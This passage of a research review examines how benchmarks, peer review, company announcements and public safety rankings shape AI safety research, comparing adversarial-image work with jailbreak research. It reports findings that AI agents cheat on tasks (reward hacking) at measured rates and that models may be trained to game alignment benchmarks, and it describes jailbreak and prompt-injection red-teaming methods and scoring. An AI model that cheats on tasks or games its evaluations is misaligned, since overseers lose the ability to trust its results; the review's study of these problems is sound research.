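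ICLR had a similar boom in benchmarks without a separate track, so the track may not have caused the boom. Xu and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR's "datasets and benchmarks" area grew by 459% between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to ICLR as a whole grew by about 160%. The area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points over the same period, so better odds of acceptance do not explain the growth. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025) reports that the area had 1,496 submissions for the 2026 meeting, nearly as many as the 1,512 in the area that covers alignment, fairness, safety and privacy together. "Benchmark" was also among the eight most frequent keywords in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. The other seven were all ways of writing "large language model" or "reinforcement learning". General-purpose language models need testing on many different tasks, and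 that alone would create a demand for benchmarks.

The 2026 classification seems to have left out the NeurIPS benchmark track. ICLR (2026) reports 3,704 accepted papers for 2025. Adding 5,290 from the NeurIPS main track and 3,257 from ICML makes 12,251, two more than the classification's total of 12,249. If the benchmark track accepted a quarter of its submissions in 2025, the classification is missing about 500 papers for that year alone. These would include any safety benchmarks the track accepted, which may be one reason dangerous-capability evaluations look so scarce.

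In 2025, 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. Without the same figure for rejected papers, it is unclear whether reviewers preferred new datasets or authors submitted little else. Either way, authors earned credit in the track mostly for adding tests, and much less for checking whether existing ones worked. Reviewers may also have missed some poor tests. In a survey after the decisions, 11% of the 155 reviewers who replied said they had judged the datasets from the paper alone.

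NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" for 2026 and widened its scope to treat evaluation as a subject of research in itself (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers invite authors to criticise existing benchmarks, repeat earlier evaluations, study what happens when scores approach the maximum, and report negative results. A submission doesn't have to introduce a model or "beat a baseline". NeurIPS (2026) also tells reviewers that a dataset presented as an end in itself does not meet the track's standard, and that they should ask which claims the data can support and under what assumptions.

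These rules could matter a good deal for safety, because someone who shows that a well-known honesty test doesn't measure honesty can get a NeurIPS paper for it. Such work usually earns little credit, and Romero says much the same of replicating earlier findings. But the track sent out its first decisions under the new rules only in September 2026, and reviewers do not always follow instructions.

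A neighbouring field offers some reason for optimism. For the 2023 meeting of the ACL, the main association for research on language processing, the organisers matched reviewers to papers by type of contribution. Papers outside the mainstream, which had previously been at a disadvantage, no longer were, according to the organisers' report, which Xu and colleagues cite. Changing who reviewed a paper may have helped more than new guidelines could.

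### What reviewers ask for

The formal rules don't show what reviewers do in practice. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist describing reviewers' habits in a set of conference reviews. Its questions include whether the results clearly improve on state-of-the-art baselines and whether the paper omits strong competitors. It lists missing comparisons, too few datasets and missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) together as a primary reason for rejection. These items support the usual complaint about machine learning reviewers, but the checklist also lists a lack of novelty as one of the most common reasons for rejection, and being the first to tackle a problem as a main reason for acceptance.

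Some reviewers want novelty and others want comparisons with baselines, and it is hard to satisfy both. Researchers who work on a problem with an existing benchmark can easily supply comparisons but will find novelty harder to claim, while those who open up a new problem have no baselines. One way to satisfy both kinds of reviewer is to publish a new benchmark with scores for a dozen existing models, because the benchmark is new and the scores provide the comparisons. This may help explain why benchmark papers have multiplied, although nobody has tested the idea.

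*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), a position paper, treats "compare with the latest SOTA" and "add more baselines" as standard requests from reviewers. It argues that such requests can push authors to compete for fragile leaderboard positions instead of explaining their contribution. It says reviewers should ask what the specific contribution is and whether the evidence supports it. The argument is sensible, but requests for baselines are often sensible too, because without them a reviewer can't tell whether a new jailbreak defence is any better than the old ones.

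Reviewers may rely on such comparisons because their task is vague. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) argue that people judging under uncertainty replace a hard question with an easier one, such as whether they would have made the same choices as the authors. Whether a paper has the highest number in its table would be another easy question. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, warned its reviewers against most of these shortcuts in 2020. Rogers and Augenstein doubted that warnings would be enough and thought conferences had to define the reviewers' task more clearly.

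This evidence describes what reviewers ask for, but it doesn't measure how much a state-of-the-art result improves a paper's chances of acceptance. Measuring that would require showing reviewers the same paper with and without the result, or at least comparing papers that narrowly beat the previous best score with papers that narrowly missed it.

Single decisions are also a poor guide. ICLR (2025) gave an outstanding paper award to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which studies why safety training is often so easy to undo. It was not a benchmark paper, so safety researchers can win the highest honours without making a benchmark. But according to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), NeurIPS had rejected the same paper the year before. Its senior author said the main contributions had not changed significantly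 in between.

### Whether benchmark papers are cited more

A few benchmark papers, such as the one that introduced ImageNet, are among the most cited in the field, but their success is weak evidence that a typical benchmark paper attracts many citations. The closest systematic comparison comes from software engineering. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) examined papers at MSR, a conference on mining software repositories, whose "data papers" present a dataset for others to use. Other researchers cited data papers less often than the rest of the conference's papers, by both the median and the mean. Using someone else's dataset brought no advantage either, since MSR papers that cited a data paper received 15.7 citations on average, against 17.0 for other papers.

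Software engineering has no leaderboard that the whole field watches, so the result may not carry over to machine learning. Evidence on machine learning datasets suggests that the rewards for making them are at least very uneven. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* found that the top 10% of language datasets were used by as many papers as the other 90%, and that the top 5% of computer vision datasets were used by as many as the other 95%. Papers usually cite the datasets they use, so the makers of a few datasets probably get most of the credit, while the typical maker gets rather little.

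A researcher deciding whether to build a safety benchmark can therefore expect conferences to accept the paper about as readily as any other, which is enough for a doctoral student who needs publications. Wide use is much less likely, and it depends on people the researcher doesn't control, including other academics and the companies that decide which tests to run on their new models.

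## How companies' reports and public rankings give a benchmark standing

When an AI company releases a model, its announcement usually includes scores on selected benchmarks. Customers, journalists and other researchers read these announcements, so a benchmark that several large companies report becomes familiar to many people who never read conference papers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that company announcements now largely define the state of the art, as peer-reviewed papers used to. If so, the makers of a reported benchmark have a source of prestige besides conferences.

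### Which benchmarks companies report

Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025, from seven American or European developers and four Chinese ones. They found 231 benchmarks in 112 of the announcements, and the rest named none.

The companies had few of these benchmarks in common. Only one company reported a score for 146 of them (63.2%), and 89 (38.5%) were reported for only one model. AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. These figures overstate the chance that companies will report a given benchmark, because the collection leaves out every benchmark that no company mentioned.

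Companies also favoured recent benchmarks. About 60% of those they reported dated from 2024 or 2025. The prestige a benchmark gains from company reports may therefore fade quickly, although one year of data can't show how long companies keep using a benchmark.

Outsiders compete with the companies themselves for this attention. Companies helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, including 19 from 2025. People working in industry made up 43.9% of all benchmark authors and 49.3% of those on benchmarks published in 2025. These percentages are shares of individual authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors affects them far more than one with five.

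Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the collection that addressed bias, potential harms or safety. For example, no announcement reported how well a model resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A broader definition of safety would include SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that was the eighth most popular benchmark, and two others that covered the accuracy and safety of health advice.

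GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, was the most popular benchmark among the Western companies. Its makers wanted to help researchers study scalable oversight, but companies used it to advertise their models' capabilities. Its makers presumably gained much recognition, but the benchmark's fame gave other researchers more reason to write hard exam questions than to study oversight.

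Companies do publish safety results, mostly in longer documents called model cards or system cards, which Baack and colleagues deliberately left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on safeguards, deception, and dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. The absence of safety from the announcements therefore shows what companies choose to advertise, but is little evidence of how much they test. A safety benchmark can still gain standing through a system card, but probably among fewer, more specialised readers.

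Researchers could estimate how much a benchmark's makers gain when a company reports it by comparing its citations before and after the first report with those of similar benchmarks that no company reported. This could overstate the gain, because companies may choose benchmarks that were already becoming popular.

### Public safety rankings

Several organisations other than the model developers publish safety rankings. MLCommons has two, AILuminate and a newer jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Stanford University researchers run HELM Safety, part of their HELM project for comparing language models. The security start-up Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

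| Ranking | What it scores | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Unsafe answers to single prompts in 12 hazard categories | Public practice set, private official set |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | The increase in unsafe answers when testers add known jailbreaks | Attack prompts private |
| HELM Safety | Results on existing safety tests | Public |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 17 benchmarks, including safeguards against weapons misuse and cheating by AI agents | Private |

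For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons sends a model 264 harmful requests and then sends the same requests rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The score is

resilience gap = share of safe answers normally − share of safe answers under attack

Across eight models with downloadable weights, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap means little without the normal rate, because a model that answered every harmful request in both conditions would have a gap of zero.

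Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. The part that attracted most attention measures "reward hacking", or how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) also compared companies in its headline.

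There is no good evidence yet that any of these rankings has changed what developers or academics work on. The tracker is too new to have had much effect, and research on cheating agents came before it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had already reported in July 2026 that cheating occurred in all the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. The tracker may now increase researchers' attention to cheating.

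Faster improvement on the hazards a ranking covers than on similar hazards it leaves out would suggest that the ranking influences developers' work. Better future scores alone would not show this, because developers might have reduced cheating anyway.

### How a known test affects a developer

A ranking can influence a developer by affecting its reputation and sales. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write that reputational risk often remains a key motive for adopting safety measures where regulation is unsettled. They also strongly recommend that people building applications consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards when choosing a model. If enough customers follow that advice, developers with poor ranks will lose sales.

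A public ranking gives a developer a reason to spend staff time and computing power on whatever it measures. Suppose a ranking tests how models respond to requests for help with weapons but not whether they flatter their users. The developer can improve its rank by working on weapons requests but not by reducing flattery, even if an hour spent on flattery would do more good. The developer doesn't need to see the test questions in advance, only to know what kind of task to expect.

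Some ways of raising a score do not make the model safer. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse the prompt even when the request inside it is harmless. Three of the five larger models in their test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they did normally, which might reflect this kind of refusal, real robustness or errors by the automated judges. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly complains that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks in company reports.

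### The case for hidden tests

*Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses game theory to study how an evaluator could encourage developers to work on more than the test. In the game, the evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society, and the developer wants a high score. Each knows about only some of the relevant tasks, and the developer may know about more of them than the evaluator does.

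If f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) is that task's share of importance, the value of the model to society is

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

The evaluator first announces how it will choose the test and calculate the score. The developer then builds a model, and the evaluator tests it. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves anything out, it can't guarantee that the developer will build the best model for society, because an important task outside the set might require a different model. The developer would gain nothing by building that model.

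The evaluator can do better by keeping its tasks secret and drawing one at random. The developer then does best by building the model with the highest average score across the possible tasks, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If these weights match the tasks' real importance, the developer builds the best model for society, even if the evaluator could not have tested everything. Otherwise, the loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's weights and the ideal ones, where B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on one task.

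An invented example shows why keeping a test secret can help. Suppose that refusing harmful requests in English and refusing them in other languages matter equally, but the evaluator has only English questions. The developer can achieve any pair of scores whose squares add up to at most 1. If the evaluator publishes its test, the developer aims for 1 in English and 0 in other languages, an average of 0.5. If the developer doesn't know which kind of question the evaluator has and thinks both equally likely, it aims for about 0.71 on each, an average of 0.71.

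Repeated testing gradually reveals the secret. Suppose the developer starts as if it had already seen one question of each kind, then sees an English question in each of three rounds. It now puts the chance of English at 80% and shifts its effort, so the average falls to 0.61. After 18 such rounds, it puts the chance at 95% and the average is 0.53, almost as low as with the published test.

Truong and colleagues derive a general limit on the damage. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, out of N tasks that matter, and the developer's initial expectations were right, then

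loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

Since the loss can never exceed B, this limit is informative only until the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches about a third of the total. With 400 tasks, that takes 134 rounds at one task per round but five rounds at 32 per round. Testing fewer tasks per round keeps the secret longer but makes the score noisier, because its variance is roughly proportional to 1/k.

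The evaluator can also counter the leak by finding tasks its test is missing, for example from users' complaints, and adding them. The researchers simulated this using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the simulated evaluator never corrected its test, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With corrections, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default.

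Keeping a test secret gains the evaluator nothing if the developer correctly guesses that it has only English questions. This matters for existing safety rankings because MLCommons and Gray Swan keep their test prompts private but publish the hazards they cover. Private prompts should make memorising answers difficult, but a developer can still concentrate on the listed hazards.

### The case for public tests

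Public tests have advantages that the model mostly leaves out. Anyone can inspect the questions, repeat the measurement and point out mistakes. If the test stays the same, this year's scores are comparable with last year's. With a private test, outsiders have to trust the organisation that runs it. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that this organisation alone controls who may take the test, how the tasks change and how the scores are calculated.

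They propose a compromise in which evaluators keep new questions secret, replace a fixed share of them every round, and publish the old ones for others to check. Any team could submit a model for the cost of the computing, and open benchmarks would continue alongside the secret ones. The proposal seems sensible, but somebody has to keep writing good questions. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while other researchers were producing hundreds a year.

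Secrecy may also make a benchmark less attractive to academics. A doctoral student with a new defence against jailbreaks needs to test many versions of it quickly, which is difficult when only the benchmark's owner can run the test. A private ranking could therefore put useful pressure on companies while drawing few independent researchers to the topic, and a public benchmark could do the reverse. AILuminate's public practice set partly avoids this problem.

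### From a company's incentives to a researcher's choice

A company can respond to a poor rank without any researcher choosing a new topic. It might retrain its model with a known method, or reassign engineers who have little say in what they work on. A ranking affects the choices of researchers elsewhere only if the company's interest changes what those researchers can gain.

Jobs are the most obvious link. If companies want better scores on jailbreak tests, they will probably hire people who have published on jailbreaks, and students will notice. Companies can also offer grants, early access to models or joint papers. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public attack competition. Researchers from Gray Swan share credit for the paper with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American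 governments' AI testing bodies. Such a project lets a young researcher meet several possible employers.

The clearest evidence that doing well on a scored safety problem can directly benefit someone's career comes from a contest that ranked people instead of models. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants attacked AI agents in a challenge organised by Gray Swan and hosted by UK AISI, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan reports that the top ten, only about one participant in 200, won fast-tracked job interviews at both organisations, as well as prizes. This doesn't show that the contest led anyone to take up red-teaming, since the winners may have been interested already.

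Close ties to companies might also influence the people who build the tests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, leave room for evaluators to favour a company that might later hire them or give them access to its models. His main illustration is a fictional family business, so it shows a possible conflict of interest rather than an actual distorted result. If he is right about the incentive, evaluators may also prefer to build tests that companies will welcome, and problems that would embarrass every developer could go longer without a benchmark.

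## From adversarial images to jailbreaks

Adversarial examples are the most complete case of a measurable safety problem attracting many researchers. Research on them took off in the 2010s, well before companies competed on public safety rankings, and has produced more than ten thousand papers. Much of the field later turned from images to jailbreaks, which are far harder to score, and this shift allows a useful comparison.

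### A score that a program can compute

In the most common version of the standard task, the attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most ε and succeeds if the model then misclassifies the image. For small photographs, a common value of ε is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Suppose four pixels have brightness 100, 150, 200 and 250. The attacker may change them to 107, 143, 200 and 250, because no pixel changes by more than 8. Changing only the last pixel, from 250 to 238, would break the rule because that is a change of 12.

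Researchers choose ε small enough that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. The original label therefore stays correct, so nobody needs to look at the altered picture to score the result.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within the limit. In 2021 the best model on its leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, correctly classified 9,223 of the 10,000 unaltered test images (92.23%). A standard set of four automated attacks made it misclassify 2,565 of these, which left 6,658. The model's makers had run another attack that made it misclassify two more, so its robust accuracy was 66.56%.

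Even that figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might fool the model on still more images. Nobody can check every permitted version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so it can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions.

A defence can look strong because it was tested only against weak attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported. Some papers even reported that a defence did better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. That is a sign of a faulty test, because the more powerful attacker can do whatever the weaker one does.

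### How the field grew

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, measured the field's size for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by their citations. A keyword search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used a safety term and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then judged random samples of titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

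| Area | Clusters | Papers | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 3,521 papers on making models easier to understand |
| Reward learning (learning from people what to aim for) | 3 | 4,039 | 2,252 papers, mostly on robots that learn from demonstrations |

The cluster on adversarial examples alone held 29% of all the papers and 72% of those in the robustness clusters. The 72% probably overstates the topic's share of robustness research in general, because the search favoured it. The keywords included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but not "distributional shift", which refers to conditions that change after training. Toner and Acharya left that term out because researchers use it throughout machine learning, so work on the problem may sit in clusters they never examined.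 The omission doesn't affect the count of 4,406 papers in the adversarial examples cluster, although some papers on the topic must lie outside it.

The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from around 2017. Their two most cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, are among the first on adversarial examples in neural networks.

Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's "perceived prestige" may have led researchers to neglect related problems. This is close to the claim about benchmark prestige, but they offered it as a hypothesis for others to explore, and counts of papers don't measure motives. Their own figures also give some reason for doubt, because interpretability research grew rapidly in the same years without a comparable score. They thought one cause of that growth in Europe might have been a 2016 privacy law that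 seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Chinese researchers took up robustness much more readily than interpretability. That fits Hendrycks and Woodside's expectation that a benchmark could interest people in China without any political agreement. But if China already had many computer vision researchers, that would explain the difference equally well.

### Which came first, the papers or the leaderboard

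MNIST dates from the 1990s and CIFAR-10 from 2009, before adversarial examples were a research problem, and both were made for ordinary image recognition. Anyone who became curious about adversarial examples in 2015 could start work without collecting any images.

The RobustBench leaderboard cannot have caused the rapid growth in research on adversarial examples, because it launched in 2020, well after that growth began. By November 2019, a reading guide by the security researcher Carlini (2018) linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers on the subject. A 2021 version of the RobustBench paper puts the total above 3,000. NeurIPS had hosted contests in 2017 and 2018, but each had a deadline and recorded only the best defences at the time.

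Most of the papers, however, appeared after the leaderboard. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. All of machine learning grew quickly in those years, so the increase is not evidence that RobustBench attracted researchers.

Researchers had no leaderboard before 2020, but they did have an informal benchmark. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers that followed nearly the same rules, and by 2018 successive papers were comparing results on the same datasets. If a benchmark drew researchers into the field, it was probably this one. Its influence is hard to date because it developed along with the field.

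RobustBench probably affected how researchers studied adversarial robustness more than how many studied it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that RobustBench's standard attacks already dominated evaluations in recent papers. It argues that the usual limit of 8 steps is unrealistically generous to the attacker, since even simple programs can detect the altered images almost every time. It also reports that the attacks were less effective on higher-resolution images.

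The leaderboard also excluded some kinds of defence, such as models that behave partly at random, because these designs often defeated the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rule could bias the leaderboard and said they would relax it if someone found a reliable way to test such models. Until then, a researcher could not earn a place on the list with a randomised defence, however good the idea was.

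### The criticism that nobody attacks this way

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples were worth studying but thought most papers on defences addressed the wrong version of the problem. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but the group could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to changes too small to notice.

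Anyone who wanted to make a driverless car crash could knock over a stop sign, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Yet the favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered so slightly that only a driverless car would misread it. Similarly, people who stream a pirated boxing match don't need to make it indistinguishable from the original, because their viewers will put up with visible changes.

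Many defences also made models less accurate on ordinary images, so an attacker who just waited for a natural mistake would find the defended model easier to fool than the original. According to an earlier analysis, one defence was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence for MNIST, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. They dropped the limit on how much an image could be changed and required only that a person could still read the digit. The defence then failed on every image.

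Researchers had a less fashionable alternative in an older line of work on attacks against spam filters, malware detectors and network security, where the attackers were real. Most work on small changes to images developed without close connections to it. The two problems are fairly similar, but the image problem has clean rules, while the older one has messier, more realistic ones. By 2018 the literature on image defences was, in the group's word, a "torrent". The group took the number of papers as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. Their opinion is informed, since one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to define the task, but they did not count the papers on each problem or ask researchers why they had chosen one over the other.

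Goodfellow had intended the small-change task as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, he defended the work as useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and said it might later matter for security. Croce and colleagues similarly call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They also list other benefits, such as models that are easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks.

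This is a reasonable defence of some of the research, but it doesn't justify the claims about security. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions essentially trained models on the score itself and did not seem to work against other kinds of change. Work on a toy problem is supposed to produce lessons that apply elsewhere, and by 2018 this work mostly had not.

### What became of the work on images

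Researchers have kept publishing on the topic. Waseda University has continued Carlini's list and found another 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, or about 240 a month. That is at least close to the average pace since 2021. The comparison is rough because a program now selects the papers, and both lists may include some work on language models.

The problem remains largely unsolved, even in its simplest form, and doubts about its practical importance persist. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most real applications have no immediate need for robust models. They cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

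Part of their argument is a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks never give the robust model any extra trouble. If all errors cost the same, the two models make equally many mistakes when

z = p × A

Suppose a standard model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, attackers supply 1% of all inputs, and every attack succeeds. The model's overall accuracy is then 94.05%, and a robust model that scores lower is the worse choice, even before counting its training cost, which can be a hundred to a thousand times higher. The comparison changes if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as it might for a bank that approves a fraudulent loan.

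Raff and colleagues then examined eight supposedly real attacks and concluded that cheaper precautions would have dealt with most of them. One exception was antivirus software, which is sold to home users. Attackers can therefore study their own copy for as long as they like, and robust methods were among the few workable remedies. The group wants benchmarks with more realistic attackers. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for much the same thing seven years earlier, and the thousands of papers published in between had not resolved their complaint.

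### Why jailbreaks are harder to score

From about 2023, researchers shifted their attention to language models. In the image task, an attack succeeds if a small change to the image makes the model mislabel it. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but harm has no formal definition, and non-experts have trouble judging whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

The move to jailbreaks also removed the limit on how far an attacker could change the input. Image attacks need a rule that keeps the altered picture close to the original, because if an attacker turns a cat into a dog, the model is right to label it "dog". A language model should refuse to help build a bomb however someone phrases the request, so any text counts as a legitimate attack. Researchers therefore have no natural equivalent of ε for comparing two attacks on equal terms.

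Early studies judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching the response for certain phrases. Later ones mostly asked another language model to decide. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, note that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence can also score almost perfectly by using a filter that resembles the judge, because both will overlook the same harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) states in its subtitle that such judges "fail to reliably measure adversarial robustness".

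Two benchmarks from 2024 were meant to give the field common standards. HarmBench is a framework for comparing automated red-teaming methods and models' ability to refuse. JailbreakBench, an open jailbreak benchmark, appeared in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. Both came after researchers had begun to move to language models, so here the shift seems to have led to the benchmarks.

Jailbreak benchmarks did not make the task as clear as it had been for adversarial images. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that HarmBench counts copyright violations as security failures. Some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text, so those models may do it without any attack. A combined score therefore reflects both a model's resistance to attack and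 its developer's choice of what to forbid.

Testing also became more expensive and harder to repeat. Researchers had studied image robustness on small datasets with small models, whereas the smallest language models in these comparisons have more than 7 billion parameters. Companies update their commercial models without notice, so a result from March may be impossible to reproduce in June. In 2025, human experts still found weaknesses that automated attacks missed, so a model might score well on an automated test only because the attacks were weak.

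### The dispute over simpler objectives

The two groups published their position papers in February 2025. Rando and colleagues argued that the field now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the toy problem it failed to solve in the previous decade. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress.

Jailbreaks are one of their six cases. Another is unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge, or the influence of particular data, from a trained model. Researchers originally wanted a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the data, and exact methods exist for that. With language models, they often want to remove a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can say precisely where to draw the line between the two. Prompt injection is a partial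 exception because a program can check whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have, though realistic test environments take a lot of work to build.

Schwinn and colleagues agreed with much of this diagnosis and proposed returning to problems with simple, measurable objectives. For example, a benchmark could test only whether a model uses slurs after being told to, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack either obtains the key or fails, and the designers know in advance that success is possible.

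Schwinn and colleagues also wanted community leaderboards, even though they blamed the field's earlier failures largely on "a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers". They objected to careless measurement. In early work on adversarial images, researchers mostly tested their own defences, often with weak attacks, and could report impressive numbers that meant little. A shared leaderboard with strong standard attacks makes that harder.

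Schwinn and colleagues proposed using credit to change what people work on. They asked reviewers to value comparable results above record scores, and to discourage attacks that have no public code or place in a standard framework. Academics would then have less reason to break the newest commercial model and more reason to study open ones. If reviewers complied, ingenious one-off attacks would be harder to publish, which might be a loss. Schwinn and colleagues conceded that people had found simple weaknesses in leading models that automated tests had missed, and that finding such weaknesses requires studying the real problem directly.

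Rando and colleagues thought a paper should either demonstrate a real danger, in which case a vague definition of harm may be good enough, or try to advance scientific understanding, in which case a narrow, formal problem is better. Schwinn and colleagues differed mainly in expecting more from the return to measurable problems. They hoped it would make progress reliable, while Rando and colleagues stressed that even the narrow problems might stay unsolved.

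Both papers also considered more optimistic views. Newer models are often harder to jailbreak than older ones, and filters on model inputs and outputs have given strong results. Rando and colleagues replied that this is progress against typical attacks, whereas security depends on the worst one. The worst attack matters for a model that could help with a weapon, where a single success may be enough, but the typical case is probably more important for a chatbot that might be rude.

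The history of the image task only partly supports the case for simple objectives. Researchers agreed on a narrow problem and eventually learned to measure it fairly well, but thousands of papers on it left the real threat much as it was. A benchmark for extracting a secret key would probably attract researchers, but someone would have to check early on whether success at it made models any safer in use.

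### Why so many researchers chose the problem

Striking examples probably started the interest in adversarial images. The first paper on the subject showed a school bus and a white dog that a neural network confidently labelled as ostriches after changes no person could see. Neural networks had just come to dominate image recognition, so the result was surprising and a little embarrassing, and it got attention without a leaderboard. Surprise alone less convincingly explains why papers kept using the same few datasets and limits for more than a decade.

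Tractability explains less than one might expect about why researchers worked on adversarial robustness. The problem was hard to solve. Defence after defence failed, and the best model on CIFAR-10 in 2021 still misclassified a third of the images under attack. The problem was very tractable in the sense that a researcher could state it precisely and finish a paper on it, but that was largely because the benchmark fixed the task, data and score.

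Cheap computing must have helped draw researchers to adversarial images, because a small university group could afford to run experiments on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The low cost is also partly a property of the benchmarks, though it is a matter of convenience, not prestige. But cost did not keep researchers away from language models later, when experiments became much more expensive.

Security funding is harder to assess because none of these studies traced who paid for the research. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It sorted 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. AI conferences and journals had published 54% of them, and security venues 24%. This research therefore probably did not come mainly from the security community, although security funders may have supported work published outside security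 venues.

Zhang also shows that researchers working on the same measurable problem aren't rewarded equally. The sample contained 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each published slightly more on defences. Zhang's explanation is that an attack needs to work only once to be a publishable discovery, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand everything. The same robustness score can measure both kinds of work, so it cannot explain the difference between venues, which is more likely due to local customs about what deserves credit. However, the sample is not neutral, since several of the reviews were specifically about one type of attack.

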